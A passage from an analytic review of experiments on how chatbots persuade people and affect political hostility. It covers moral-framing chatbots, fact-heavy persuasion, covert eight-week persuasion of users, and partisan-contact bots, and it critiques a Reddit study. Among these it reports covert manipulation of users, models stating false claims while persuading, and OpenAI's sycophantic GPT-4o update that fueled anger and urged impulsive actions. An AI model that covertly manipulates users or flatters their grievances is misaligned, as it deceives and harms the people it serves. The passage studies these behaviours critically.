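Another experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning the direction of persuasion. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One argued for deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results, and the other for utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Each of the 124 participants discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of the chatbots and decided after each discussion whether the harmful act in the dilemma was appropriate.

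In ten of the dilemmas, the harm would bring a greater benefit, so the two principles conflict. In the other ten, the benefit is too small to justify the harm, so both principles reject it. Let *I* be the share of the conflicting dilemmas in which a person rejects the harm, and *C* the share of the others. The two scores are:

utilitarian score: *U* = *C* − *I*

deontological score: *D* = *I* ÷ (1 − *U*)

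Someone who rejects the harm in 9 of the 10 dilemmas with a small benefit and 6 of the 10 with a large benefit has a *U* of 0.3 and a *D* of 0.86. If a chatbot then persuades them to accept the harm in two more of the large-benefit dilemmas, *U* rises to 0.5 while *D* falls only to 0.8. The method can therefore detect that a person cares more about consequences without caring much less about rules.

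The two groups had similar scores a week before the conversations. Afterwards, people who had talked to the deontological chatbot scored 0.90 SD higher on the deontological measure than those who had talked to the utilitarian one. Two weeks later the gap was still 0.53 SD. On the utilitarian measure, people who had talked to the utilitarian chatbot scored 0.98 SD higher at first and 0.73 SD higher after two weeks. These are large effects, and regression to the mean can't explain them because it would affect both groups alike.

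Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants had internalized the chatbot's principles. However, the follow-up reused the 20 dilemmas that participants had discussed with the chatbot, so some may just have remembered their answers.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether the change carried over to other questions. After the dilemmas, participants rated 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, mandatory vaccination, gun restrictions and the death penalty. The researchers estimate that the deontological chatbot strengthened people's attachment to rules, which made them less willing to vote for each of the 11. They suggest that people more attached to rules prefer to avoid responsibility for a change that might be wrong. The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect.

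These estimates cover only the part of the chatbot's influence that came through changes in the deontological score. They don't show that total support for each policy fell, and something else about people with high scores may explain why they disliked the proposals. The dilemmas are also a poor model of a grievance, since they are about what someone should do when every option is bad. A person who cares more about rules may be quicker to blame a landlord for missing a legal deadline, but Lyu and colleagues did not ask anyone about blame.

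### Facts and moral appeals

If moral language were especially persuasive, chatbots that used it should change more minds than chatbots that recite facts. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, is the largest test of this and the *Science* study that Burn-Murdoch cited in support of his simulation. Across three experiments, 42,357 people in the UK took part a total of 76,977 times. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of 707 political statements, discussed it with one of 19 models and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes.

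In each conversation, the researchers gave the model one of eight instructions at random. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to present many facts, tell stories, listen before arguing, or use moral reframing, which means presenting a position in terms of values the listener already holds. These invented arguments for a law on rental deposits show how moral reframing differs from moral-emotional language.

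| Approach | Argument that landlords should have to return deposits within ten days (facts and wording invented) |
|---|---|
| Many facts | Tenants waited 47 days on average last year. They won six in ten disputes, and the typical sum was $640. |
| Moral reframing, for someone who values order | Tenants have to pay their rent on the day it is due. Landlords should meet their deadlines too. |
| Moral-emotional language | It is shameful that greedy landlords sit on money they stole from struggling families. |

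The instruction to present facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. The basic instruction moved them by 8.34 points, and moral reframing did significantly worse than that. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

None of the eight instructions asked for emotional or condemning language, so the experiments did not test the last row of the table. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that moral reframing may work better when a person does it, because people may see an AI as less empathic.

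Models with information about the user's views or background were only 0.43 points more persuasive than models without it. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), which reports a smaller pair of studies, likewise found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A chatbot that remembers a user's values may therefore gain little by appealing to them, although it could still use a remembered grievance in its arguments.

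The models that presented the most facts also got more of them wrong. When told to present facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62 percent of its claims, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions. The errors don't seem to be what persuaded people. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Telling a model to make things up increased its false claims but didn't make it more persuasive.

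False claims could matter more when a user has a grievance than when they are debating policy. If a chatbot lists ten laws a landlord may have broken, and three of them don't apply, it gives the tenant three unfounded reasons to be angry at the landlord.

### Chatbots that campaigned for candidates

The other large set of experiments took place around real elections. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people talk to a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates. In the United States, more than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favored either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, according to AEI, an American think tank. That is roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements in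 the 2016 and 2020 elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters a little over two points toward him, Smithsonian Magazine reports.

Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where the effects were about three times as large. They also prevented some chatbots from citing facts, which cut the effect by more than half in Canada and by 78 percent in Poland, according to Science in Poland. This is stronger evidence for the importance of facts than a count of claims is, because these chatbots still tried to persuade people but could not cite facts.

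They also examined which of 27 strategies the chatbots used. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, factual arguments were among the strongest predictors of persuasion, while emotional appeals were rarer and less persuasive. AEI lists stirring up anger among the less effective strategies. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the test without facts because the chatbots chose their own strategies. The chatbots may have turned to emotion when facts were not working, and strategies they rarely used are hard to judge.

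Participants whose chatbot supported the candidate they already preferred came to prefer that candidate more strongly, according to Smithsonian Magazine. This fits the finding by Rathje and colleagues that chatbots make users' opinions more extreme by agreeing with them.

Together, the two projects give little reason to think that chatbots need moral outrage to win an argument. But they measured what people believed or whom they preferred, and language that fails to change a person's opinion could still make them angry. For example, a voter who hears a chatbot call a candidate a disgrace might keep the same preference but leave furious at the candidate or the chatbot. Facts could also produce outrage without any emotional language, as the fact-checks on X did.

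### Do opposing arguments harden views?

An argument that clashes with a person's values might also push them further the other way, which psychologists call a backfire effect. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this among 336 people who discussed US defense spending with chatbots. One chatbot argued for cuts and another for increases, both by appealing to fiscal responsibility, while a third stayed neutral. Participants rated how much they wanted to cut or raise spending, from 1 to 8, before and after the conversation.

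Average support for spending fell by 0.44 points with the chatbot that argued for cuts, fell by 0.25 with the neutral chatbot, and rose by 0.18 with the chatbot that argued for increases. Only the chatbot that argued for increases had a detectable effect compared with the neutral one.

Wise and colleagues attribute the influence of two chatbots to their framing of the issue in terms of values. The experiment can't establish this, because the researchers also told these two chatbots to persuade and told the neutral one not to. A chatbot that argued just as hard without appealing to values might have influenced people as much.

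The evidence that the chatbots backfired is also weak. The researchers counted 12 of 35 conservatives as reacting against the chatbot that argued for cuts, and 32 of 62 liberals as reacting against the one that argued for increases. But 32 is the number of liberals who kept the same rating, which is different from moving further away from the chatbot's position. The backfire effect is smaller when only people whose ratings moved away are counted.

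| Participants | Moved away from the chatbot that opposed their side | Moved the same way with the neutral chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives, toward more spending | 12 of 35 (34%) | 9 of 35 (26%) |
| Liberals, toward less spending | 7 of 62 (11%) | 9 of 68 (13%) |

These differences could easily be due to chance. Many liberals also started near the bottom of the scale, so they had little room to move down.

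The researchers based their claim that people with extreme views became more entrenched on their reading of the conversations and of what participants wrote before and after. One conservative began by saying that defense mattered because the world is unsafe and ended by calling it "a very huge necessity for citizens", which is the same position stated more emphatically. The researchers did not test statistically whether such changes were more common after opposing arguments.

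The transcripts do contain visible anger. Eight of the 60 conservative men became confrontational, mostly with the neutral chatbot or the one that argued for cuts, and one liberal shouted in capital letters at the chatbot that argued for increases. Their anger was at least partly directed at the chatbot. A company that wants its chatbot to challenge angry users would have to consider this risk, because a user cursing at the chatbot has probably stopped weighing its arguments.

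### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss an assigned topic. Participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia notes, so the effects might not occur in real political settings. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people choose their own topics.

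Researchers built a chatbot service with web search, voice and a phone app, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After people had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. The first group kept the ordinary chatbot. The second group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally, such as when someone asked about jobs or the economy. The third group used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then, during the final survey, had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

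| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Change on a 5-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages on basic income | 54 words | 212 words |

The covert effect was small, and its margin of error, from 0 to 0.069 SD, included zero. The 1-point change in support for the monthly payment was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

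Velez and colleagues had picked basic income because they expected it to come up often and thought few people would have firm opinions about it. But after five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered an argument about it. The researchers then added suggested conversation topics and an economic news story to the app for all users. By the end, 60 percent of the covert group had seen basic income mentioned at least once, but the chatbot had raised it in only 3.4 percent of their conversations.

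### What the field experiment changes

Predictions based on short experiments often assume that an effect measured after one paid conversation would spread to everyone who uses a chatbot. The field experiment makes it possible to check that assumption. Among people who completed the final survey, the covert instruction increased the share who had heard the chatbot argue its side at least once by 51 percentage points. If each of them had moved as far as people did after the overt conversation, the average change across the group would have been:

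0.51 × 0.36 SD = 0.18 SD

The actual average was 0.034 SD, less than a fifth of that, so rarity explains only part of the shortfall. The researchers estimated that even people who did hear the argument moved by only about 0.07 SD.

One likely reason is that a passing remark about basic income in an answer about something else is much less persuasive than a conversation devoted to basic income. Hidden persuasion can evidently work in a conversation about the topic. Before the eight weeks began, the researchers paid the same participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that had a similar covert instruction. It moved their attitudes by 0.17 SD, and about 0.10 SD of this remained three weeks later.

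Timing also matters, because people answered questions about basic income right after the overt conversation, while many in the covert group had last heard the argument days or weeks earlier. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after a month. If the same share of the overt effect remained, it would be about 0.13 to 0.15 SD after a month, still roughly four times the covert effect.

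Hearing the argument more often did not seem to help either. The third of participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard it in about 1.9 conversations over eight weeks, compared with about 0.8 for the third with the fewest, but their attitudes changed no more. Both groups heard it too rarely for the comparison to show what daily repetition would do.

In most of the experiments with agreeing chatbots, researchers arranged the conversations and questioned people right afterwards. To predict the effect on all users, we would also need to know how often people have such conversations on their own and how long the effect lasts.

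### Why the result may not apply to angry users

The covert chatbot in the field experiment opposed each participant's view, so the experiment can't show what eight weeks of agreement would do. Someone who resents their landlord already believes the landlord is at fault, so the relevant question is whether a chatbot strengthens or prolongs that resentment or adds a wish for punishment. Velez and colleagues measured support for a policy, which gives people no culprit to blame, and did not ask how angry people were.

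The main obstacle to covert persuasion also disappears when users bring up the subject themselves. The chatbot had to wait for an opening to mention basic income and could then spend only a few sentences on it. When a tenant opens the app to complain about a deposit, every reply can be about what the landlord did. In that respect, the conversation is more like the paid discussion of social media than a passing remark about basic income in an answer about jobs.

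Users may also be less resistant to a chatbot that agrees with them. Participants in the covert group were 0.13 SD more likely than those with the ordinary chatbot to think their chatbot was trying to persuade them, and 0.11 SD less inclined to keep using it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot is also less persuasive when people think it is biased. Velez and colleagues therefore argue that a company that tried to manipulate its users would risk driving them away. That risk would deter a company less if its chatbot endorsed users' grievances, because people in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues saw agreeing chatbots as unbiased and enjoyed using them more.

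On the other hand, a chatbot that agrees with a user may have less room to change the user's view. The overt conversation moved people by half a point on a 5-point scale partly because it gave them opposing arguments they may never have considered. A tenant who has been angry for a month has probably already thought of most of the reasons to be angry, so the chatbot may add little unless it supplies a new fact or accusation.

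## Experiments on hostility between political camps

People often feel warmer toward their political opponents after talking for a few minutes with a suitably designed chatbot. The effect depends on how the chatbot disagrees and which party it claims to belong to, and most of it fades within weeks. Researchers gave nearly all of these chatbots a purpose, such as arguing for moderation or speaking for the other party, so the experiments don't show how ordinary chatbots affect hostility between political camps.

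### Feeling thermometers

Researchers usually measure affective polarization with a feeling thermometer, a scale from 0 (extremely cold) to 100 (extremely warm) on which people rate how they feel about a group. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, used it with 1,983 Democrats and Republicans. Before the experiment, participants gave their own party an average of 74.1 and the other party 26.6:

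affective polarization = warmth toward own party − warmth toward the other party = 74.1 − 26.6 = 47.5

This score falls when people warm to their opponents or when they cool toward their own party. Other researchers ask only about opponents, or about anyone who disagrees with the participant on a particular issue.

A low rating differs from outrage because it concerns a whole group rather than something someone did, and people can give it without wanting anyone punished. A Democrat could rate Republicans at 20 for ten years without being angry on most days. The same person could be outraged at a Democratic mayor for taking bribes and leave their ratings of both parties unchanged.

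Some questions come closer to measuring outrage. Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, also asked how selfish, hypocritical and mean opponents were, which is closer to contempt. Kim and colleagues asked about support for violence against the other party, an extreme form of the wish to punish. Their chatbots had no detectable effect on this support, but it rarely exceeded 20 on a 100-point scale to begin with, so it had little room to fall.

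### Disagreeing while listening

Hruschka and Appel tested whether the way a chatbot disagrees with people matters. In two experiments in early 2025, 1,035 Americans rated their positions on the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy. Most then talked with a chatbot based on GPT-4o-mini that argued against their most extreme position. A control group talked with it about firefighters. All participants knew they were talking to an AI and had to send at least six messages.

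| Chatbot | How it might answer someone who wants stricter gun laws (invented) |
|---|---|
| Blunt | Stricter laws do not work. Criminals ignore them. |
| Receptive | I understand why shootings worry you. Stricter laws might still miss many criminals, who often get guns illegally. |
| Receptive and listening | The same answer, followed by: What has shaped your view of this? |

The blunt and the listening chatbots made people's positions less extreme by about the same amount, 0.28 and 0.27 SD compared with the control group. But they had different effects on how people felt about those who disagreed with them.

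| Comparison | Warmth toward people who disagree | Opinion of their character |
|---|---|---|
| Listening chatbot, compared with the chat about firefighters | +0.23 SD | +0.31 SD |
| Listening chatbot, compared with the blunt chatbot | +0.55 SD | +0.31 SD |

Judging by the figures for warmth, the blunt chatbot left people roughly 0.3 SD colder toward their opponents than the chat about firefighters did. Hruschka and Appel warn that such a chatbot could fuel polarization, but the ratings of character show no such harm. The effects are also smaller than they may sound, because the SDs are for changes in people's ratings, which vary less than the ratings themselves.

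The receptive chatbot that asked no questions appeared only in the first experiment. It did better than the blunt chatbot on warmth and opinions of character, but it did not reliably improve either compared with the chat about firefighters. Polite wording may therefore only keep disagreement from doing harm, and the benefit may come from asking people about their views. This is uncertain, because the margin of error for opinions of character included an improvement of up to 0.46 SD over the firefighter chat.

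People who had used the listening chatbot were also 0.29 SD more willing than those who had used the blunt one to talk to someone who disagreed with them. They tended to adopt its receptive style during the conversation, but they were no more receptive than the others when they later replied to another participant's opinion on a different topic.

### Opponents who agree

Kim and colleagues varied the chatbot's stated party instead of how it argued. Participants described their position on an issue of their choice. The chatbot, based on GPT-4.1, then presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them for up to four exchanges. The researchers told the chatbot to stay civil in every case.

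The table shows the results using the example of a Democrat who wants stricter gun laws. The changes are relative to people whose chatbot belonged to their own party and agreed with them.

| Chatbot | Change in affective polarization | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat who wants stricter gun laws | Comparison group | |
| Democrat who opposes them | −3.1 points | Less warmth toward own party |
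| Republican who wants them | −5.3 points | More warmth toward the other party |
| Republican who opposes them | −3.0 points | More warmth toward the other party |

Kim and colleagues attribute these results to people's expectations. The Democrat in the example expects a Republican to oppose stricter gun laws, so meeting one who does reveals nothing new about Republicans. A Republican who wants stricter laws gives the Democrat a reason to doubt that party determines opinion. After such conversations, people placed the other party 11.3 points closer to their own position on a 100-point scale than the comparison group did. The chatbot reduced hostility without detectably changing people's own positions.

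The effect of the opponent who disagreed doesn't fit this explanation, because people expect opponents to disagree. The researchers suspect that the chatbot's civil tone was partly responsible for this effect, which disappeared when they counted only participants who had correctly recognized the chatbot's position. In a comparison the researchers had not planned in advance, the two kinds of conversation that broke expectations, taken together, reduced affective polarization by 2.7 points more than the two that confirmed them.

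Disagreement from a member of the user's own party lowered affective polarization, but it is a doubtful remedy for outrage. It worked mostly by making people colder toward their own party, so a Democrat could become less fond of Democrats and stay just as furious at Republicans. It also had a detectable effect only among Democrats, whereas agreement from a member of the opposing party reduced affective polarization in both parties.

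### A simulated member of the other party

People may be surprised by a political opponent even when that opponent disagrees with them. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) told chatbots to answer as a typical member of the party opposing the participant's would. For one of their five studies, they recruited 753 Democrats and analyzed the 679 who passed checks such as not switching browser tabs too often.

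| Ten-minute activity | Participants | Warmth toward Republicans afterwards (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a simulated Republican about environmental policy | 198 | 29.2 |
| Debating with a chatbot whether cats or dogs are better | 244 | 17.0 |
| Playing the video game Space Invaders | 237 | 17.1 |

The control group that debated pets with a polite AI felt no warmer toward Republicans than the control group that played a game, so chatting with a polite AI was not enough to produce that warmth.

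The comparison still has two weaknesses. Participants who talked to the simulated Republican had to pretend to be nonpartisan policy researchers, which may have made them more open-minded. The groups were also uneven after the exclusions, perhaps because more hostile people dropped out of one group than another. A later study of 1,104 Democrats reduces both concerns. Their task was to learn how Republicans think, without playing a researcher, and the study measured warmth before and after a five-minute chat. The simulated Republican still raised warmth by 9.8 points compared with the chat about pets.

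The effect likely occurs because people know little about their opponents. In another study with 500 partisans, Democrats greatly underestimated how much Republicans cared about buying environmentally friendly products. The simulated Republican was also too extreme, scoring 3.1 on a 5-point scale of such attitudes, while real Republicans averaged 3.7. But its score was closer to the truth than the Democrats' guesses, so talking to it made their beliefs more accurate.

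Lira Luttges and colleagues also had an LLM rate the conversations. The simulated opponents differed from the pet chatbot mainly in how often they contradicted stereotypes, and less in how friendly or empathic they were. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' explanation, but Luttges and colleagues did not test it by varying the amount of surprising information.

The conversations also affected what people did. In a study of 1,069 Democrats and Republicans, participants chose whether to spend three minutes talking to a real member of the other party or reflecting on their own death. Of those who had spent five minutes with a simulated opponent, 67 percent chose to talk to the real person, compared with 61 percent of those who had chatted about pets.

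### Milder views without warmer feelings

People can moderate their views without liking their opponents any better. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) had 811 Americans discuss US support for Ukraine with GPT-4o for six minutes. With some participants, the chatbot argued for the middle of a 7-point scale. It was instructed to make the others feel validated and more confident in their opinions.

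The chatbot that argued for the middle moved participants 0.39 points closer to it than the validating chatbot did. Some of this effect remained a month later. But the two groups did not differ in how warmly they felt toward people with a very different opinion, or in whether they thought such people shared their moral values. The only measure of hostility that improved was how well participants said they could understand these people.

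Walter's second experiment, with 838 people, was about immigration. Participants talked to a chatbot, talked to a person who would earn a dollar for moving them toward the middle, or read a list of the same arguments. The three groups did not differ reliably in how close to the middle they ended up.

Talking to the chatbot raised participants' agreement that opponents share their moral values by 2.9 points out of 100. The increase in warmth toward opponents was not statistically significant. When participants could give part of a dollar to someone on the other side, each of the three groups gave an average of 20 to 25 cents. Participants who had tried to persuade an opponent came to feel slightly more negative about opponents and said they understood them less.

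People learn little about their political opponents from arguments about Ukraine or immigration, which may be why Walter found less change in feelings than Lira Luttges and colleagues did. If so, a chatbot that persuades an angry user to take a milder position on immigration might not reduce the user's contempt for the other side.

### Arguing against one's own view

Teachers sometimes have students argue for a position they reject, because this can open their minds. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) expected that doing this with a chatbot would reduce hostility. They had 469 people argue for or against their own view on a political issue, while a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 took the opposite side. Another 58 people wrote an essay without a chatbot.

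Arguing for one's own view narrowed the gap between how people rated their own side and their opponents by 0.21 SD more than arguing against it did. This is probably because the chatbot took the opposite side. People who defended their own view heard a good case for the other side, while those who argued against their own view heard an articulate defense of what they already believed, which may have discouraged them from reconsidering it.

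Among people who argued against their own view, hostility fell by 0.26 SD more when the chatbot looked for common ground than when it tried to win. For people defending their own view, a friendly discussion and a hard debate reduced hostility about equally. That differs from Hruschka and Appel's results, perhaps because Zhu and colleagues presented the exercise as a role-playing game, in which people expected the chatbot to argue with them.

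Feeling warmer toward opponents did not make people more committed to democratic norms. Among people who argued for their own view, support for these norms fell by 0.35 SD relative to those who wrote an essay for it. The essay groups were small, and 44 percent of all answers started at the top of the scale, so they could not rise. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a warmer rating as proof of greater tolerance in general.

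### Whether agreeable conversation inflames people

In these experiments, congenial conversations did not always inflame people. A conversation can be congenial because the chatbot is friendly, agrees with the user, or condemns people the user dislikes. Friendliness had no effect on hostility in the chat about pets, and it made disagreement less harmful in Hruschka and Appel's experiments. The most effective conversation that Kim and colleagues tested included agreement, although it came from a supposed opponent.

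Walter's first experiment tested validation more directly. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) calls the control group's chatbot "confirming", which describes its instructions better than Walter's term, "neutral". People who talked to it felt no colder toward their opponents than people whose chatbot had argued for a middle position, and the gap between liberals' and conservatives' positions did not widen. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports that opinions and hostility can move in different directions on Reddit, too.

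A chatbot that shares the user's politics and criticizes the same opponents is more worrying. The closest match in Kim and colleagues' experiment was a chatbot that belonged to the user's own party and agreed with them. People who talked to it ended up with more affective polarization than any other group. But every participant had a political conversation with a chatbot, so we can't tell whether this one increased hostility or merely failed to reduce it. Walter's comparison has the same problem.

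A better test would have one chatbot agree with people about an issue, another agree and also condemn their opponents, and a third discuss something neutral. If hostility rose only after the condemnation, developers could reduce the risk by preventing chatbots from condemning opponents, without making them disagree with users. Researchers should also ask participants how angry they are about a particular act, because a feeling thermometer, which measures warmth toward a group, could miss a change in outrage.

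### How long the warmth lasts

| Experiment | Time until follow-up | What remained of the reduced hostility |
|---|---|---|
| Lira Luttges and colleagues, study of 1,104 Democrats | One week | About a fifth |
| Zhu and colleagues | Two weeks | None, when measured on a new topic |
| Kim and colleagues | At least four weeks | No detectable effect |
| Hruschka and Appel | No follow-up | Unknown |

Lira Luttges and colleagues compare a 4.3-point rise in warmth in one of their studies to reversing eight years of growing hostility between the parties. The comparison is misleading if most of the rise disappears within a week. The researchers suggest that people could repeat the conversations, which is easier with a chatbot than with a stranger, but nobody has shown that the effects would accumulate.

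If one pleasant conversation has little effect after a month, one infuriating conversation may not have much effect by then either. The danger would then come mainly from repeated conversations about the same grievance, which none of these experiments tested.

### Calming chatbots and the people who would use them

Researchers designed these conversations to have particular effects. Walter gave the chatbot a list of arguments for moderation, and Hruschka and Appel specified the kinds of phrases it should use. An earlier study, *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), also used AI to improve political conversations. Walter, Hruschka and Appel all warn that the same technology could make people more hostile if given different instructions.

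Hostility can also be reduced without chatbots. Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues (2022) tested 25 interventions to reduce animosity and antidemocratic attitudes among 32,059 American partisans. Walter notes that the most effective was a short video that was the same for everyone. A chatbot can adapt to each person, but it would have to do better than a good video to justify the extra effort.

Participants also had reasons to keep talking to the chatbot, whereas ordinary users can close the app as soon as it disagrees with them. Zhu and colleagues paid about $24 an hour and still discarded 27 percent of the completed first sessions because of poor quality. In Hruschka and Appel's experiments, participants could not finish the survey until they had sent enough messages.

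Users tend to prefer agreement, so many would probably choose a chatbot that agrees with them. Kim and colleagues' participants were most satisfied with a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them. Satisfaction was 0.80 points lower on a 5-point scale when a chatbot from their own party disagreed, but only 0.28 points lower when one from the opposing party agreed. Trust in AI fell in all three of the other groups. Participants in Walter's first experiment also enjoyed and trusted the validating chatbot more than the one that argued for moderation.

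Lira Luttges and colleagues measured people's reluctance to talk with political opponents by offering 608 people a choice between a political conversation and thinking about their own death. On average, people found three minutes with a simulated opponent about as unpleasant as 5.1 minutes of thinking about death, and three minutes with a real opponent about as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes. A simulated opponent is therefore less unpleasant to talk to than a real one, but perhaps few people would seek one out.

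Better design could make disagreement more appealing. Hruschka and Appel's participants were much more willing to return to the listening chatbot than to the blunt one (by 1.35 SD), even though both had argued against them. A company could choose to have its chatbot use that style when a user condemns the other party, but the experiments don't show that chatbots already do.

An ordinary chatbot might still make users feel somewhat warmer toward the other party without playing an opponent. A Democrat who asks why many Republicans oppose a climate bill could get an answer that corrects a stereotype, as the simulated Republican did, but one who asks for help mocking those Republicans is less likely to get such an answer. The effect of everyday use therefore depends partly on which of these requests people make, whereas in these experiments the researchers chose the task.

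## Evidence from real use

Chatbots have sometimes fed users' anger in real conversations, in a few cases to the point of encouraging violence. But records of real use rarely show what the same people would have felt without the chatbot, so they are weak evidence of how often chatbots make people angrier. The largest study of this kind, of political comments on Reddit, concluded that ChatGPT's release made comments more polarized but less hostile. The increase in polarization is probably a statistical artifact.

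### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

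OpenAI trains its models to favor replies that score well on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how a new signal can change which reply wins. Suppose a user complains that their sister skipped their father's birthday, and the model writes two replies.

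| Reply | Main signal (0–10) | User rating (0–10) | Score if ratings count for 10% | Score if ratings count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests that the sister may have been exhausted | 8 | 5 | 7.7 | 6.5 |
| Says that the sister is selfish | 6 | 9 | 6.3 | 7.5 |

Switching from the smaller weight to the larger one makes training favor the reply that blames the sister over the first reply, although nobody told the model to blame anyone.

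OpenAI's checks before the release did not catch the problem. The model did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release tests did not include one for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' positive response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. In Chi and colleagues' study, raters often missed endorsement and found endorsing replies about as helpful as others, which suggests why a company can't rely on users to report this kind of problem.

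The episode is good evidence that ordinary training can produce a chatbot that feeds anger, because OpenAI could see the conversations and had little reason to exaggerate. But OpenAI's account describes the model's replies and gives no figures on how often they fueled anger or how users felt afterwards. The release took two days, so some users presumably got the new version before others. OpenAI might still be able to estimate the effect on users by comparing how angry the two groups' messages were during that time.

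### Political comments after ChatGPT's release

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* examines r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. The researchers collected 6,882,091 posts and comments by 334,002 authors and looked for changes after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022.

Political talk may change every winter, so the researchers compared the change after ChatGPT's release with the change at the same time a year earlier. This method is called difference-in-differences:

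estimated effect = (after − before, in 2022–23) − (after − before, in 2021–22)

In both years, "before" means September to November and "after" means December to February.

The researchers measured political slant by the words and phrases that Democrats or Republicans in Congress favored in 2021. "Gun violence" moves a comment toward −1, the liberal end of the scale, and "gas prices" moves it toward +1, the conservative end. ChatGPT's release moved liberal authors' comments 0.0030 closer to −1 and conservative authors' comments 0.0026 closer to +1.

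This shift is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The researchers call it substantial, equivalent to moving a typical comment into the most extreme 30 percent on its side. That comparison exaggerates the shift because at least half of all comments scored exactly zero, which means a tiny change in score can move a comment past many others.

### Authors who drifted back to the middle

A more serious problem with the result is how the researchers classed authors as liberal or conservative. They used the average slant of each author's posts from June 1 to December 1, 2021, which includes the whole "before" period of the comparison year.

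Suppose an author with no strong leaning happened to write about gun violence several times in October 2021. The study would class them as liberal. If they were writing about other things by January, their comments would look more moderate even though their politics had not changed. This is regression to the mean, which can also look like persuasion when people rate the same act twice. In this study it would affect the comparison year but not the year of ChatGPT's release, because both halves of that year fall outside the months used to classify authors.

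The average slant in each period can be calculated from the study's coefficients. In the table, positive numbers mean a more conservative slant than in September to November 2021.

| Period | Liberal authors | Conservative authors |
|---|---|---|
| September–November 2021, used to classify authors | 0 | 0 |
| December 2021–February 2022 | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
| September–November 2022 | +0.0043 | −0.0020 |
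| December 2022–February 2023, after ChatGPT's release | +0.0042 | −0.0023 |

Liberal authors hardly moved after ChatGPT's release, and conservative authors moved slightly toward the middle. Almost all of the reported polarization comes from the comparison year, when both groups became more moderate. For liberals the calculation is:

(0.0042 − 0.0043) − (0.0029 − 0) = −0.0030

The researchers' conclusion would hold if both groups normally became more moderate every winter and ChatGPT prevented this in 2022–23. But if the move toward the middle came from how the study classified authors, there was no reason to expect it again a year later.

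### Further signs of an artifact

The researchers repeated their analysis with three false release dates to check whether an existing trend or the November 2022 midterm elections could explain the shifts. The results are what we would expect if the classification were causing the shifts.

| False release date | Shift in liberal authors' comments | Shift in conservative authors' comments | Expected from the classification alone |
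|---|---|---|---|
| November 30, 2021 | +0.0033 | −0.0030 | Toward the middle, because the months used to classify authors had just ended |
| May 30, 2022 | +0.0036 | −0.0020 | Toward the middle, because those months began on June 1 of the comparison year and made authors look more extreme |
| November 8, 2022 | −0.0009 | −0.0004 | Little change, because the whole comparison period fell within those months |

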